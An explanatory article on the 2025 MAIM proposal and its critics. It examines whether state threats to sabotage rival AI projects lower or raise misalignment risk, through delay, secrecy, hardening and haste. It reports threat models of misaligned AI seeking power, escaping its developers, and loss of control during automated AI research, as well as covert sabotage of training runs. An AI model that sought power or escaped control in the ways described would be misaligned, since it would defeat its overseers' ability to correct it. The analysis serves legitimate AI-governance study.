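# Threatened sabotage of rival AI projects and its effect on misalignment risk

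## What a sabotage threat is, and four ways it can change misalignment risk

A sabotage threat is a state's declared or understood readiness to disable a rival's AI project if that project becomes too dangerous. The sabotage could range from covert tampering with a project's computers to missile strikes on the data centres where companies train their most capable systems. Since 2025, several strategists have argued that states which threaten one another in this way will not dare to race for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and that the standoff will slow its arrival. Their critics expect the threat to fail, to start a war, or to make AI projects secret and hurried, so that engineers are less likely to notice when a system has gone wrong.

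### Why a state might fear a rival's AI project

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, roughly define an AI system as aligned if it acts as its designers or users intend. A misaligned system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers train modern systems rather than writing out their goals line by line, and Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe two ways training can go wrong. Developers may specify the wrong goal, or they may specify the right one but the system may form an inaccurate internal version of it. Since more power helps with almost any goal, a sufficiently capable system might seek power whatever its goal. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop such a system.

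Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that wants governments to prepare for a halt to AI development. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is.

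Competition plausibly increases misalignment risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a toy model from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who compares a developer's capability frontier (the most capable system it has built or deployed) with its safety range (the highest capability it can handle safely). Development is safe while the frontier stays within the range. When tests show that the frontier is about to exceed the range, the developer has to stop, which is hard if it fears losing a race. Speed is also harmful in itself. If racing doubles the pace, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it, so they will have learned less about safety by the time any given capability arrives.

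A government may knowingly accept this. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government on the verge of superintelligence that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If America holds back, the government sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it instead, and it considers Chinese dominance at least as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, because that seems the smaller risk. For everyone else, restraint may be safer. If Chinese engineers were no more likely to lose control, American restraint would leave at most a 2 per cent chance of loss of control (10 per cent of 20 per cent), against 10 per cent if America goes ahead.

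Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a rival has reason for alarm whether or not the builders keep control of their AI. If the project succeeds and they keep control, they may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that even nuclear-armed rivals cannot resist. If they lose control, the rival's population is in as much danger as their own. A promise to build carefully therefore addresses only the fear of lost control, and may increase the fear of domination, since a well-controlled superintelligence is what would let its owner dominate.

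### Red lines, denial and punishment

Deterrence means discouraging someone from an act by threatening a response that would make it not worth doing. Suppose a man plans to fence off a lane he shares with a neighbour, and she announces that she will respond as soon as he puts the first post into the ground. Placing that post is her red line, the act that triggers the response. If she threatens to pull out every post overnight, she is practising deterrence by denial, because he expects to end up without a fence. If she threatens to sue him for his house, she is practising deterrence by punishment, because the fence may stand but he will regret building it. If she breaks his digging tools before he has placed any posts, because she doubts she could remove a finished fence, she has carried out a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

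Sabotage of an AI project is mostly a form of denial, since it aims to stop the project from succeeding. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) casts doubt on how effective it would be. Developers who notice tampering can return to the last sound copy of their system and carry on, so sabotage probably only delays a project. A government that wanted a stronger threat might then turn to punishment, with attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Strategists generally consider punishment more escalatory than denial.

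### An accounting of the risk

The effect of a threat on misalignment risk depends on two factors. For any chosen period:

risk = (chance that someone builds a dangerous system) × (chance that it is misaligned, given how they built it)

"Dangerous" here means capable enough that losing control of the system would be a catastrophe. In an invented example, the chance that a dangerous system is built over a decade is 50 per cent without any threat, and the chance that it is misaligned if built is 20 per cent, so the risk is 10 per cent. If a threat cuts the chance of building to 30 per cent and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 6 per cent. But if the projects that go ahead do so in hiding and in a hurry, and their chance of misalignment rises to 40 per cent, the risk is 12 per cent. In this example, the threat reduces the risk only if the chance of misalignment stays below one third.

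The length of the period matters a good deal. Almost any obstacle looks like a success over two years, but over thirty years somebody may well build the system with or without the threat. The risk then depends almost entirely on the second factor, unless governments have used the time to agree on a lasting limit.

A threat also has a selection effect, because it stops the visible and poorly guarded projects first. The second factor concerns finished projects, and these are then more likely to come from programmes that rivals could not see or could not reach. The same threat can therefore lower the first factor and raise the second.

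The formula leaves out war, but any judgement of the policy should include it. Barnett and Scher rate four possible futures by their dangers. Their "Threat of Sabotage" future, in which states hold back each other's AI by threatening interference, gets a middling rating for loss of control and a high one for war. A national race by the United States gets a high rating for both. These ratings are the judgements of two analysts who openly favour a halt, and nobody has measured the risks.

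### Delay, secrecy, hardening and haste

A threat can affect the two factors in four ways. The fence-builder can respond by delaying the work, hiding it behind a tarpaulin, posting a guard, or rushing to pour the concrete in one weekend.

Delay lowers the chance that anyone builds a dangerous system within the period, and it also lowers the chance of misalignment if people use the time. Researchers can develop and test better alignment methods, and legislatures and diplomats, whose work nobody can speed up at will, have time to catch up. If the threat deters everyone from starting the dangerous project, safety researchers can keep working undisturbed, but if attacks do damage, that time may go into repairs.

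Delay can also be wasted. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the years before 2020 as an accidental pause. Until OpenAI's language model GPT-3 appeared that year, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and the essay considers their largely theoretical work poor. This is weak evidence about a sabotage standoff, though, because those researchers had no capable systems at all. If a standoff froze the frontier, researchers could still study every system below it, and for longer. The halving argument applies in reverse here, since at half the pace each generation stays in the laboratory twice as long. The essay's objection is stronger if the remaining problems appear only in systems above the red line, because waiting below it would not expose them.

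A sudden jump in capability at the end of a standoff could also cancel out the time gained by waiting. Chips and algorithms keep improving while the largest projects are paused, which is why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to slow AI but not halt it permanently. Eventually a developer could pass the old frontier without a huge data centre. If the standoff collapsed then, AI could advance through several levels of capability in quick succession, and developers might have less time at each level than if they had never waited.

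Secrecy acts on the second factor. A project that fears attack has reason to hide its location, progress and methods, which shuts out the independent testers, regulators and fellow researchers who might catch a misaligned system. Katzke and Futerman describe a superintelligence built in a race as one built "quickly, in secret, and without public input". They also doubt that a project could stay hidden from a foreign government, which can watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers. This suggests that a project could hide well enough to lose its outside checks but not well enough to escape attack. Secrecy can also lead a rival to attack by mistake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state firing missiles at a data centre in the false belief that a rival is training its most advanced system there.

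Hardening means protecting a project by burial, isolation, dispersal or tight security, and it takes money and attention that could have gone to alignment. Hendrycks and colleagues note that putting data centres underground is expensive and slow. Katzke and Futerman add that cutting computers off from outside networks and closely monitoring staff may deter the best researchers, and that gathering everything in one secure place makes a better target. Hardening also has benefits, because it slows the project down and the security that keeps spies out may make it harder for a misaligned system to escape.

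The effect of better security on the rival is harder to judge. A state that can keep pace by stealing a competitor's work may have less reason to attack, so better protection against theft could make an attack more likely. Barnett and Scher conclude that a stable standoff needs security strong enough to keep AI systems out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for governments to see each other's progress and interfere with it. Nobody has shown that any level of security meets both conditions, and a developer under threat has strong reason to make its security too tight to meet the second.

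Haste is the attempt to finish before the attack comes. If attack grows more likely as a project nears completion, its managers gain by shortening the last stretch, and that is where safety testing matters most. The incentive depends on the threat being leaky. Where a rival can reliably see the project and reliably stop it, sprinting gains nothing; where the rival might miss, or might hesitate, a sprint may pay. (Game theorists have modelled this choice between waiting and hurrying.)

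Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a worry that doesn't fit neatly into any of the four channels. States in a long standoff may train their AI systems to police and outmanoeuvre an adversary, which would reward power-seeking, the tendency that makes misalignment dangerous. They concede that states would train systems to favour their own side anyway, so the extra harm is uncertain. Weighing this possible harm against the time gained, they find it unclear whether deterrence would raise or lower misalignment risk.

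### From a moratorium to a standoff

The idea of stopping AI projects by force reached a wide public in March 2023, when *TIME* published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. He was responding to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause, which he thought far too short. He wrote that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long as the sixty-odd years the field had taken to reach its current state. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with a ceiling on computing power that would fall over the years and a record of every advanced chip sold. If a country outside the agreement assembled a large cluster of these chips, he wrote, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

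Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum immediately objected that this threatened countries that had not signed any agreement. One conceded that the policy made sense for anyone who thought doom more than 99 per cent likely, but called it "absolutely insane" for those who put the likelihood below 20 per cent. In the formula's terms, they were disagreeing about the second factor.

Another objection, which the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) repeats from the journal *Telecommunications Policy*, is that governments honouring a pause could not enforce it on unwilling governments of sufficient size. This is a serious problem for a treaty, because its members need the holdout to comply and keep complying. Sabotage doesn't require the rival's consent, but a large state can retaliate.

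In December 2024, *The Manhattan Trap* predicted that rivals might attack an American superintelligence project, whereas airstrikes had previously been discussed as a policy. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, what advocates of an American race believe, which is that superintelligence would bring decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. China or Russia would then expect an American project to end their nuclear deterrent, and might risk a limited attack to stop it. A state could race without serious danger of war only if its rivals had not grasped the stakes, if it could deceive them about its progress, or if they thought they might win. Katzke and Futerman reject the first possibility because it removes the reason to race, and the second because the project would be too large to hide. In the third case, the race would be so close that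 no one could spare time for safety.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the game is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. In their illustrative payoffs, two states that both hold back get 10 each, and two that both race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so they think imperfect inspection could be enough. They answer Yudkowsky that once leaders understand the danger, fear of the conflict "may be enforcement enough". The argument assumes that leaders are rational and well informed. Katzke and Futerman chose that premise because their opponents rely on it, but it may not describe any actual government.

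Hendrycks and colleagues turned the prediction into a strategy in March 2025. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, a standoff in which each state expects rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. MIRI's researchers continued with the other approach, and by November Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) had published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes halting dangerous advances by treaty. Mutual assured AI malfunction requires no treaty at the outset because it relies on each state's fear for its own survival for enforcement.

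## Mutual assured AI malfunction, the 2025 proposal

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this standoff. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. Their strategy also asks governments to keep advanced chips and dangerous systems away from terrorists, and to keep their own AI industries competitive. Most of the debate since has been about its third part, deterrence by mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

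### From one state's lead to a stalemate

Hendrycks and colleagues first argue that a state that alone possessed AI systems better than any human scientist could design new weapons faster than its rivals could counter them, and might find a way to disable their nuclear forces. They compare those rivals to the Aztecs facing the Conquistadors. Promises of good behaviour would do little to reassure them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the proposal, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) observe that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

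Even a small lead might cause this alarm. The usual worry is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. If one country started a recursion while its rival was a few months behind, the gap could widen until the rival was unable to close it. Human oversight would also be at its weakest during a recursion, so Hendrycks and Khoja expect even allies of the country attempting one to be gravely concerned.

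Rivals would also be able to carry out sabotage. Companies train their most capable systems on billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are hard to bury. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies was remarkably lax in 2025, and that states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer that tried to fix these weaknesses quickly would fall behind its competitors.

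Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from the motive and the means for sabotage that the standoff exists by default. They write that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in".

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as an escalation ladder, from mild to severe. It starts with espionage, which tells a state what its rival is building. Covert sabotage follows, in which insiders or hackers spoil a system's training so that the system turns out worse than its developers expected. If this fails, the state can move to open cyberattacks and then to physical strikes on data centres, though they doubt that strikes would be necessary. The final step is to threaten targets unrelated to AI. As MIRI explains, a ladder gives the target a chance to back down at each step. An attacker who is unsure how well the milder measures work can also try them first.

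Hendrycks and colleagues then apply this reasoning to an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, a government programme that would gather the best researchers and try to win the race. They draw its possible outcomes as a tree that branches on whether rivals sabotage the project, whether it outpaces China, whether its managers keep control of a recursion, and whether it produces superintelligence or a decisive weapon. Along one path the project avoids sabotage, pulls ahead of China and stays under control, but yields no superweapon. The balance of power hardly changes, yet Beijing still treats the attempt as a severe escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues consider severe escalation the typical result and human extinction the worst one. The tree is useful for showing how many things have to go right, but it doesn't give the probability of any path, and most of the probability may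 lie on a good ending even if many endings are bad.

If every state reasons this way, none makes the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues predict a stalemate that postpones superintelligence and "curtails many loss of control scenarios".

### A forecast and a recommendation

This argument contains a forecast that states will hold back each other's AI by threatening sabotage, and a recommendation that they preserve this standoff and make it more stable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complained that they could not tell which one Hendrycks and colleagues meant. A defender of the proposal, replying beneath their article, conceded that it could have been clearer. The defender read the forecast as a description of the present, in which states can watch and cripple one another's projects and would have reason to do so. On this reading, the recommendation is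 to keep projects vulnerable as the technology changes, for example by agreeing not to fortify them.

The claim that the standoff already exists is the weakest part of the forecast. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed by the same authors, was less sure, saying they "expect it will become the default regime". MIRI asked why, apart from export controls, nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) reported that American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay ahead, and that most accounts described Chinese officials as expecting a gradual contest with no approaching moment of defeat. The vulnerability may already exist, but a standoff also requires leaders to expect an attack and adjust their plans accordingly, and there was little sign of that.

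Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, put numbers on the forecast. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) For simplicity he assumes that the United States leads and China threatens sabotage, though he notes that Russia may have more reason to attack because it cannot otherwise compete. His version of the argument has three premises, each conditional on the ones before:

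1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. (about 70 per cent)
2. China then carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. (about 60 per cent)
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war. (about 60 per cent)

Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. They are one analyst's estimates, and raising each by ten percentage points would give 39 per cent, while lowering each by ten would give 15 per cent. The same figures also imply about a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States keeps racing. Delaney suggests that it might do so in hardened underground data centres, or by spreading the training across many sites. This may be the worst outcome for misalignment, because the project survives and its developers have strong reasons to work secretly and quickly.

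There are several reasons to doubt the first premise. Wildeford and Delaney point out that China stayed only about six months behind from 2022 to 2025 and could probably steal a leading American system. They also think states could harden their nuclear forces enough to survive an AI-enabled first strike. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence probably couldn't disable every warhead and that dozens might remain. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the proposal's online summary, itself calls undermining nuclear deterrence "a high bar". If AI advances too fast, China may not notice in time to respond, but if it advances slowly, the United States may never gain a decisive lead for China to prevent. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would give China time to see the danger and act.

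People who agree on the forecasts may still disagree about the recommendation, because it also depends on values. Delaney compares a successful standoff with an American race that China doesn't interrupt. He values the standoff as the chance of solving alignment with the extra time it provides, multiplied by the value of a future that the United States and China share. He values the race as the chance of solving alignment without that time, multiplied by the value of a future that the United States dominates. As an invented example, suppose the extra time raises the chance of success from 60 to 80 per cent. Then anyone who thinks a shared future is more than three quarters as good as an American one should prefer the standoff. If the standoff also carries a one-in-ten chance of a war that leaves nothing of value, the threshold rises to five sixths.

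The recommendation also relies on the forecast. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the American research organisation RAND, warned that a state might attack too early because it had misjudged a rival's progress. They also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that pursuing total dominance is the coercive act, and that threatening to stop it is self-defence. They also argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would push states towards early attacks even if no one had proposed MAIM, so critics are really objecting to the race itself.

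This answer works only if states would threaten sabotage anyway. If they would not, persuading them that a rival's data centre is an act of war creates a new danger. Delaney lists raising China's concern about superintelligence among the steps a supporter of MAIM might take, which suggests that the standoff would have to be partly created. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once officials understand the stakes, and they note that mutual assured destruction (MAD) would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may well be right, and the objection would then lose its force, but the critics are objecting to what governments might do before that happens.

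### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) deliberately recalls MAD (mutual assured destruction), under which neither side launches its nuclear weapons because the other could still launch its own in return. Wildeford and Delaney, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, identify seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and ask whether each is present in the AI case.

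| What makes nuclear deterrence work | Wildeford and Delaney on AI | If sabotage comes first, with no retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| A launch is a clear red line | Absent: a state can creep towards superintelligence in small steps | Objection stands, since the saboteur must know when to act |
| Everyone can see an attack coming | Absent: states may hide projects, and outsiders may misjudge how capable a system is | Objection stands |
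| The victim knows who attacked | Absent: AI could imitate another country's methods | Objection mostly falls |
| The means of retaliation survive a first strike | Uncertain | Objection mostly falls |
| Retaliation succeeds | Uncertain: developers can rebuild data centres or move the work | Stands as a doubt about whether sabotage works |
| States rarely lose control of the weapons | Uncertain: an AI system might escape its developers | Becomes a reason to sabotage |
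| Both sides understand the situation | Absent so far | Objection stands, though officials could learn |

The last column follows from Hendrycks and Khoja's September 2025 answer. Under MAD, a state promises to strike back after an attack, whereas under MAIM it promises to strike before a rival's project succeeds. Because the saboteur has not been attacked, it needs neither weapons that survive a first strike nor a way to identify an attacker. The developer also does not need to know who would sabotage its project, as long as it expects somebody to. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. They add that MAD has worked despite several strains on its assumptions.

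The proposal's own *TIME* op-ed caused some of the confusion by saying that dangerous rival projects should expect "retaliation", which is the logic of MAD. Still, the clarification answers the two objections about a surviving arsenal and an identifiable attacker, at least as Wildeford and Delaney stated them.

Attribution also matters when states use sabotage to send a message. Hendrycks and Khoja say that escalating interventions would "communicate rising discomfort", and that if other communication fails, an early attack would itself show a rival that it had crossed a line. An anonymous attack does this poorly, because a company whose training run fails may not know whether the cause was sabotage or an ordinary fault, let alone which government objected or to what. Covert sabotage can slow a project without attribution, but the project's managers won't learn from it how to avoid the next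 attack unless the saboteur admits responsibility and so risks retaliation.

Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War. MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain from striking first, while MAIM would keep both sides constantly prepared to do so. MAIM's targets would also include the United States and China, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons, as Iran could not when its nuclear sites were attacked. The comparison with Iran therefore supports the claim that states sometimes strike first, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would strike an equal.

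### Whether a state would carry out the threat

David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's analysis of MAIM, drew up a list of conditions that any deterrent must meet:

1. A state can't take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. Its capability to respond is credible.
5. Its will to respond is credible.
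6. The threatened cost exceeds what the other side would gain.
7. The other side responds to costs and benefits.

The conditions on red lines and on the effectiveness of attacks need separate evidence. Much of the early dispute over MAIM was about will, potency and responsiveness, which are matters of motive.

States might be unwilling to carry out such attacks. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments regard training an AI system as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. A leader would have to be very confident that a rival's project was about to upset the balance of power before reversing those attitudes. China might also see no reason to attack if it expects to copy or steal each American advance soon after it appears, since it would never fall far behind. Delaney adds that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts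 that current methods will lead to superintelligence. The target can also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of a nuclear strike.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and military hackers need little justification, because spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology is already their job. They also see no reason to think Chinese analysts are less alert to AI than American ones. Delaney adds that states will take great risks to protect their sovereignty, and that an American promise to respect China's would give China little assurance once no one could enforce it.

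The evidence that governments would carry out sabotage is stronger for milder methods than for more severe ones. Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises, where players act out a crisis as governments, the United States and China commonly sabotage each other's AI projects in secret. He had not seen an exercise in which sabotage of any kind halted development. Players risk nothing, so the exercises are weak evidence about missile strikes, but covert interference is close to what governments already do to each other. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If he is right, the threat to destroy the rival's whole AI industry is hard to believe. Delaney also expects attacks to become much less likely as the methods become more severe, although a war over Taiwan would make strikes on American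 soil seem less far-fetched.

Hendrycks and Khoja use American nuclear policy to argue that a threat can work without a precise red line, because no rival has taken down the American power grid even though nobody knows exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response. But a state planning to sabotage American AI faces the same vague threat, so the example also suggests that this threat already protects American data centres, especially those that share their power supply with a city. Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce this problem by separating AI facilities from other infrastructure. The ladder also helps somewhat, because an attacker can start with something too small to provoke a war.

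The defence is strongest on will, one of the three conditions on motive. A government that feared a rival's project would probably interfere with it in some way, but it is much less certain that the interference would be severe enough to stop the project.

### Whether the threat would outweigh the prize

Rehman and colleagues make a stronger objection, which applies even if everyone believes the threat. They write that halting a project to avoid sabotage would impose "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because the state loses the project either way. The threat therefore gives it little reason to stop.

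A little arithmetic shows how far this goes. Let p be the chance that sabotage ends the project. Let G be what the state gains by finishing the project rather than halting it, and let L be what an attack costs on top of the lost project, such as wrecked equipment or a wider conflict. A state that simply weighs averages will halt if

p × L > (1 − p) × G, which is the same as p > G ÷ (G + L)

If L is zero, the right-hand side equals one, so sabotage deters only if it is certain to succeed. This is the strictest form of the RAND point. With an invented gain of 100 and extra loss of 10, sabotage has to succeed about 91 per cent of the time to deter. If the extra loss is also 100, a success rate above 50 per cent is enough.

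Rivals can strengthen the threat by improving their sabotage. They can also raise L by turning to punishment, which Abecassis thinks MAIM would need because mere delay seems too small a penalty to outweigh world dominance. But if the target has nuclear weapons, the more an attack would harm it, the more reason its rivals have to avoid that attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer each objection separately, but they don't show that any one set of attacks is both credible and damaging enough.

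The third way is to make halting more attractive. The RAND argument overlooks what a state may get in return for halting. Suppose, on an invented scale, that dominance is worth 100, parity 60 and subjugation nothing. A state that expects its rival to continue gains 100 by finishing instead of halting, because halting would mean subjugation. If the rival would halt in return, finishing gains it only 40. If sabotage also imposes an extra loss of 40, the success rate needed to deter the state falls from 71 to 50 per cent. Delaney thinks such a bargain plausible, since a China worried enough to attack American projects would probably accept limits on its own. An offer of mutual restraint therefore makes the threat considerably stronger, but each side needs some way of checking that the other has stopped.

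Abecassis's last condition is that leaders respond to costs and benefits, though they needn't be perfectly rational. He points out that states are often averse to risk, so a government might give up a project with a good average return if there was a high chance of losing a huge investment. This makes the threat more effective than it would be if governments considered only average returns. Delaney adds that the American public doesn't care much about gaining a decisive strategic advantage but would care a great deal about nuclear war.

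However, private companies drive AI development, and a government may let them continue because it fears that any interference will make it lose the race. Wildeford and Delaney warn that American politicians might call a settlement with China a surrender to blackmail, although Delaney notes that the government could present a slowdown as a response to its own safety concerns. Abecassis doubts that either country is content with the status quo. China wants to match or surpass the United States in science and technology, and some Americans see AI as a way to defend Western values against a rising China.

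A government that doesn't know whether superintelligence is close, whether anyone could control it or whether sabotage would work might hold back for fear of the unknown, or it might assume the worst about its rival and rush ahead. MAIM depends on leaders responding to the threat of sabotage by holding back. This is more a condition that nobody can assess in advance than an objection to the proposal, and it may depend on who is in office.

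### If the rival carries on anyway

Hendrycks and Khoja's broadest defence is that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. It is meant to delay dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement with inspection and enforcement. They argue that even if a rival were determined to build superintelligence, threats would still steer it away from the riskiest methods, if states made clear that an intelligence recursion would bring the harshest response. The rival would also have to spend heavily on protecting itself, leaving less for research. And if it fortified its project and refused to negotiate, other states would have good evidence of its intentions and could "justifiably consider sober next steps".

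The point about risky methods matters most for misalignment. A developer that avoided a recursion would keep human researchers involved in designing each generation of systems, so the chance of misalignment might fall even if the threat failed to stop the project. The RAND objection doesn't apply to this benefit, because a developer that changes its methods loses only speed. But the benefit depends on the saboteur being able to tell a recursion from ordinary AI-assisted research. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes.

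Hendrycks and colleagues advise states not to fortify their projects, because this would destabilise the standoff, yet the argument from cost treats the expense of fortification as a point in the threat's favour. Fortification may also take some resources away from safety work. It makes the "sober next steps" harder to take, and those steps presumably come from the upper part of the escalation ladder, where a state's willingness to act is most in doubt.

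The incentive to hurry is even stronger if, as Mazarr points out, a state that reaches superintelligence before its rivals attack could use it to prevent the attack. Rehman and colleagues expected both sides to watch each other with near paranoia, in what they called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". To address the fear of mistaken attacks, Hendrycks and Khoja recommend regular talks and agreed steps of escalation, which would probably help, but they say less about a developer that believes it is almost finished.

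Wildeford and Delaney write that a state that refused to accept the standoff could commit itself to massive retaliation against any maiming attack, fortify its projects and make its progress hard for outsiders to assess. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a standoff without clear red lines and agreed rules of escalation. The defender who replied beneath their article accepted that such a state would have several attractive ways to undermine MAIM, and called the threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening", since it can protect a data centre as effectively as concrete.

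Two of the three RAND authors have since turned to resilience. Mazarr would pair promises not to attack with dispersed, concealed and well-defended AI infrastructure, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make American AI harder to disrupt. Such measures would remove the vulnerability that MAIM depends on. A rival that still believed in MAIM could respond by attacking before the defences were ready. The proposal's defender explicitly allows for this, replying that a state can threaten to maim a project that tries to build a large underground data centre.

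## Automated AI research as the trigger for sabotage

A government that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project has to decide what would make it act. Hendrycks and colleagues point to intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research and design their own successors. MIRI notes that Hendrycks and colleagues also list expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattack as critical capabilities in their appendix, but recursion is the activity that they and their defenders present as a red line.

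### Why they chose recursion

To illustrate recursion, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI system that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human. Its developer makes 10,000 copies, which work around the clock on the next generation of systems, and that generation then takes over the research. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, the developer would make a decade of progress in a year. A rival that started level and continued at the ordinary pace would then be nine years behind.

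The developer would also have weak control over its own systems. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that controlling a recursion requires controlling its first step, and that the safeguards on present systems are only partly reliable. Engineers also can't test the later steps at full scale without risking the disaster they want to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that if people start a recursion at full speed, losing control is "highly likely and the default". Nobody can safely test this judgement, but the choice of red line doesn't depend on it, because rivals would also fear a recursion that stayed under control.

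They also expect governments to accept risks in a recursion that they would refuse elsewhere. In their account, scientists on the Manhattan Project feared that the first atomic device might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, but officials afraid of losing an AI race might accept one in ten or more.

A threat to sabotage only recursions could give a determined developer a reason to choose a safer method, whereas a general threat against AI progress would not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a 60 per cent chance of winning a race if it starts a recursion and a 40 per cent chance if people stay in charge of the research. It will choose the recursion. If rivals stop half of all advanced projects, whatever their method, the chances fall to 30 and 20 per cent, and the recursion is still the better bet.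 If rivals instead attack only recursions and stop half of them, the chances are 30 and 40 per cent, and the developer does better to keep people in charge.

Suppose rivals sometimes confuse human-run research with automated research. In this example, the developer is then better off keeping people in charge than automating the research only if rivals stop fewer than a quarter of human-run projects.

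### A late line that developers can approach gradually

David Abecassis of MIRI objects that a recursion is about the latest possible trigger. Companies already want AI systems that write software on their own, and few people would consider that aggression. The same systems could start designing their successors, and soon afterwards one of those successors might build a cyberweapon capable of disabling a nuclear arsenal. A rival state would have to notice the change and respond before then, which Abecassis thinks requires better monitoring and faster reactions than any state is likely to have.

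A developer can also approach the line in steps that are each too small to justify a war, which strategists call salami slicing. Abecassis expects AI's help to researchers to grow smoothly from one generation of systems to the next, so there may be no particular day when AI goes from assisting researchers to working autonomously. Steps short of the line can be dangerous too. In a May 2026 review of a risk report by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, objected that the report had missed the possibility of AI research speeding up substantially before it was fully automated.

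Abecassis thinks that moving the line back to the capabilities that make a recursion possible doesn't solve the problem. Training a model to program better probably also makes it better at AI research, whether or not the developer intends this. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often extend its abilities after training with new techniques and software tools. A foreign government would face all these uncertainties from a distance. Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at chip manufacture or large concentrations of computing power.

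Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't make a convincing threat about an activity it can't see, and it would be able to see the activity only if the threat worked. He suggests that a state could avoid this problem by threatening targets with no clear link to dangerous AI, but other states have good reason to resist such blackmail.

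### Arnold's four observation problems

In an essay for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold identifies four difficulties in seeing a rival's progress: the available evidence may be a poor guide, progress may be too fast, laboratories are dispersed, and spying could itself lead to escalation.

Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but a developer can also advance through better algorithms, new model designs or more efficient learning from data. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek spent considerably less on it, and needed much less infrastructure, than American developers of leading models, and it partly credited better algorithms. Arnold cites a report in *The Cipher Brief* that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The example shows that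 a government can misjudge a rival by watching its hardware. It is weaker evidence that a government would miss a recursion, since R1 was far from one. However, DeepSeek released R1 publicly, while a government might keep its project secret.

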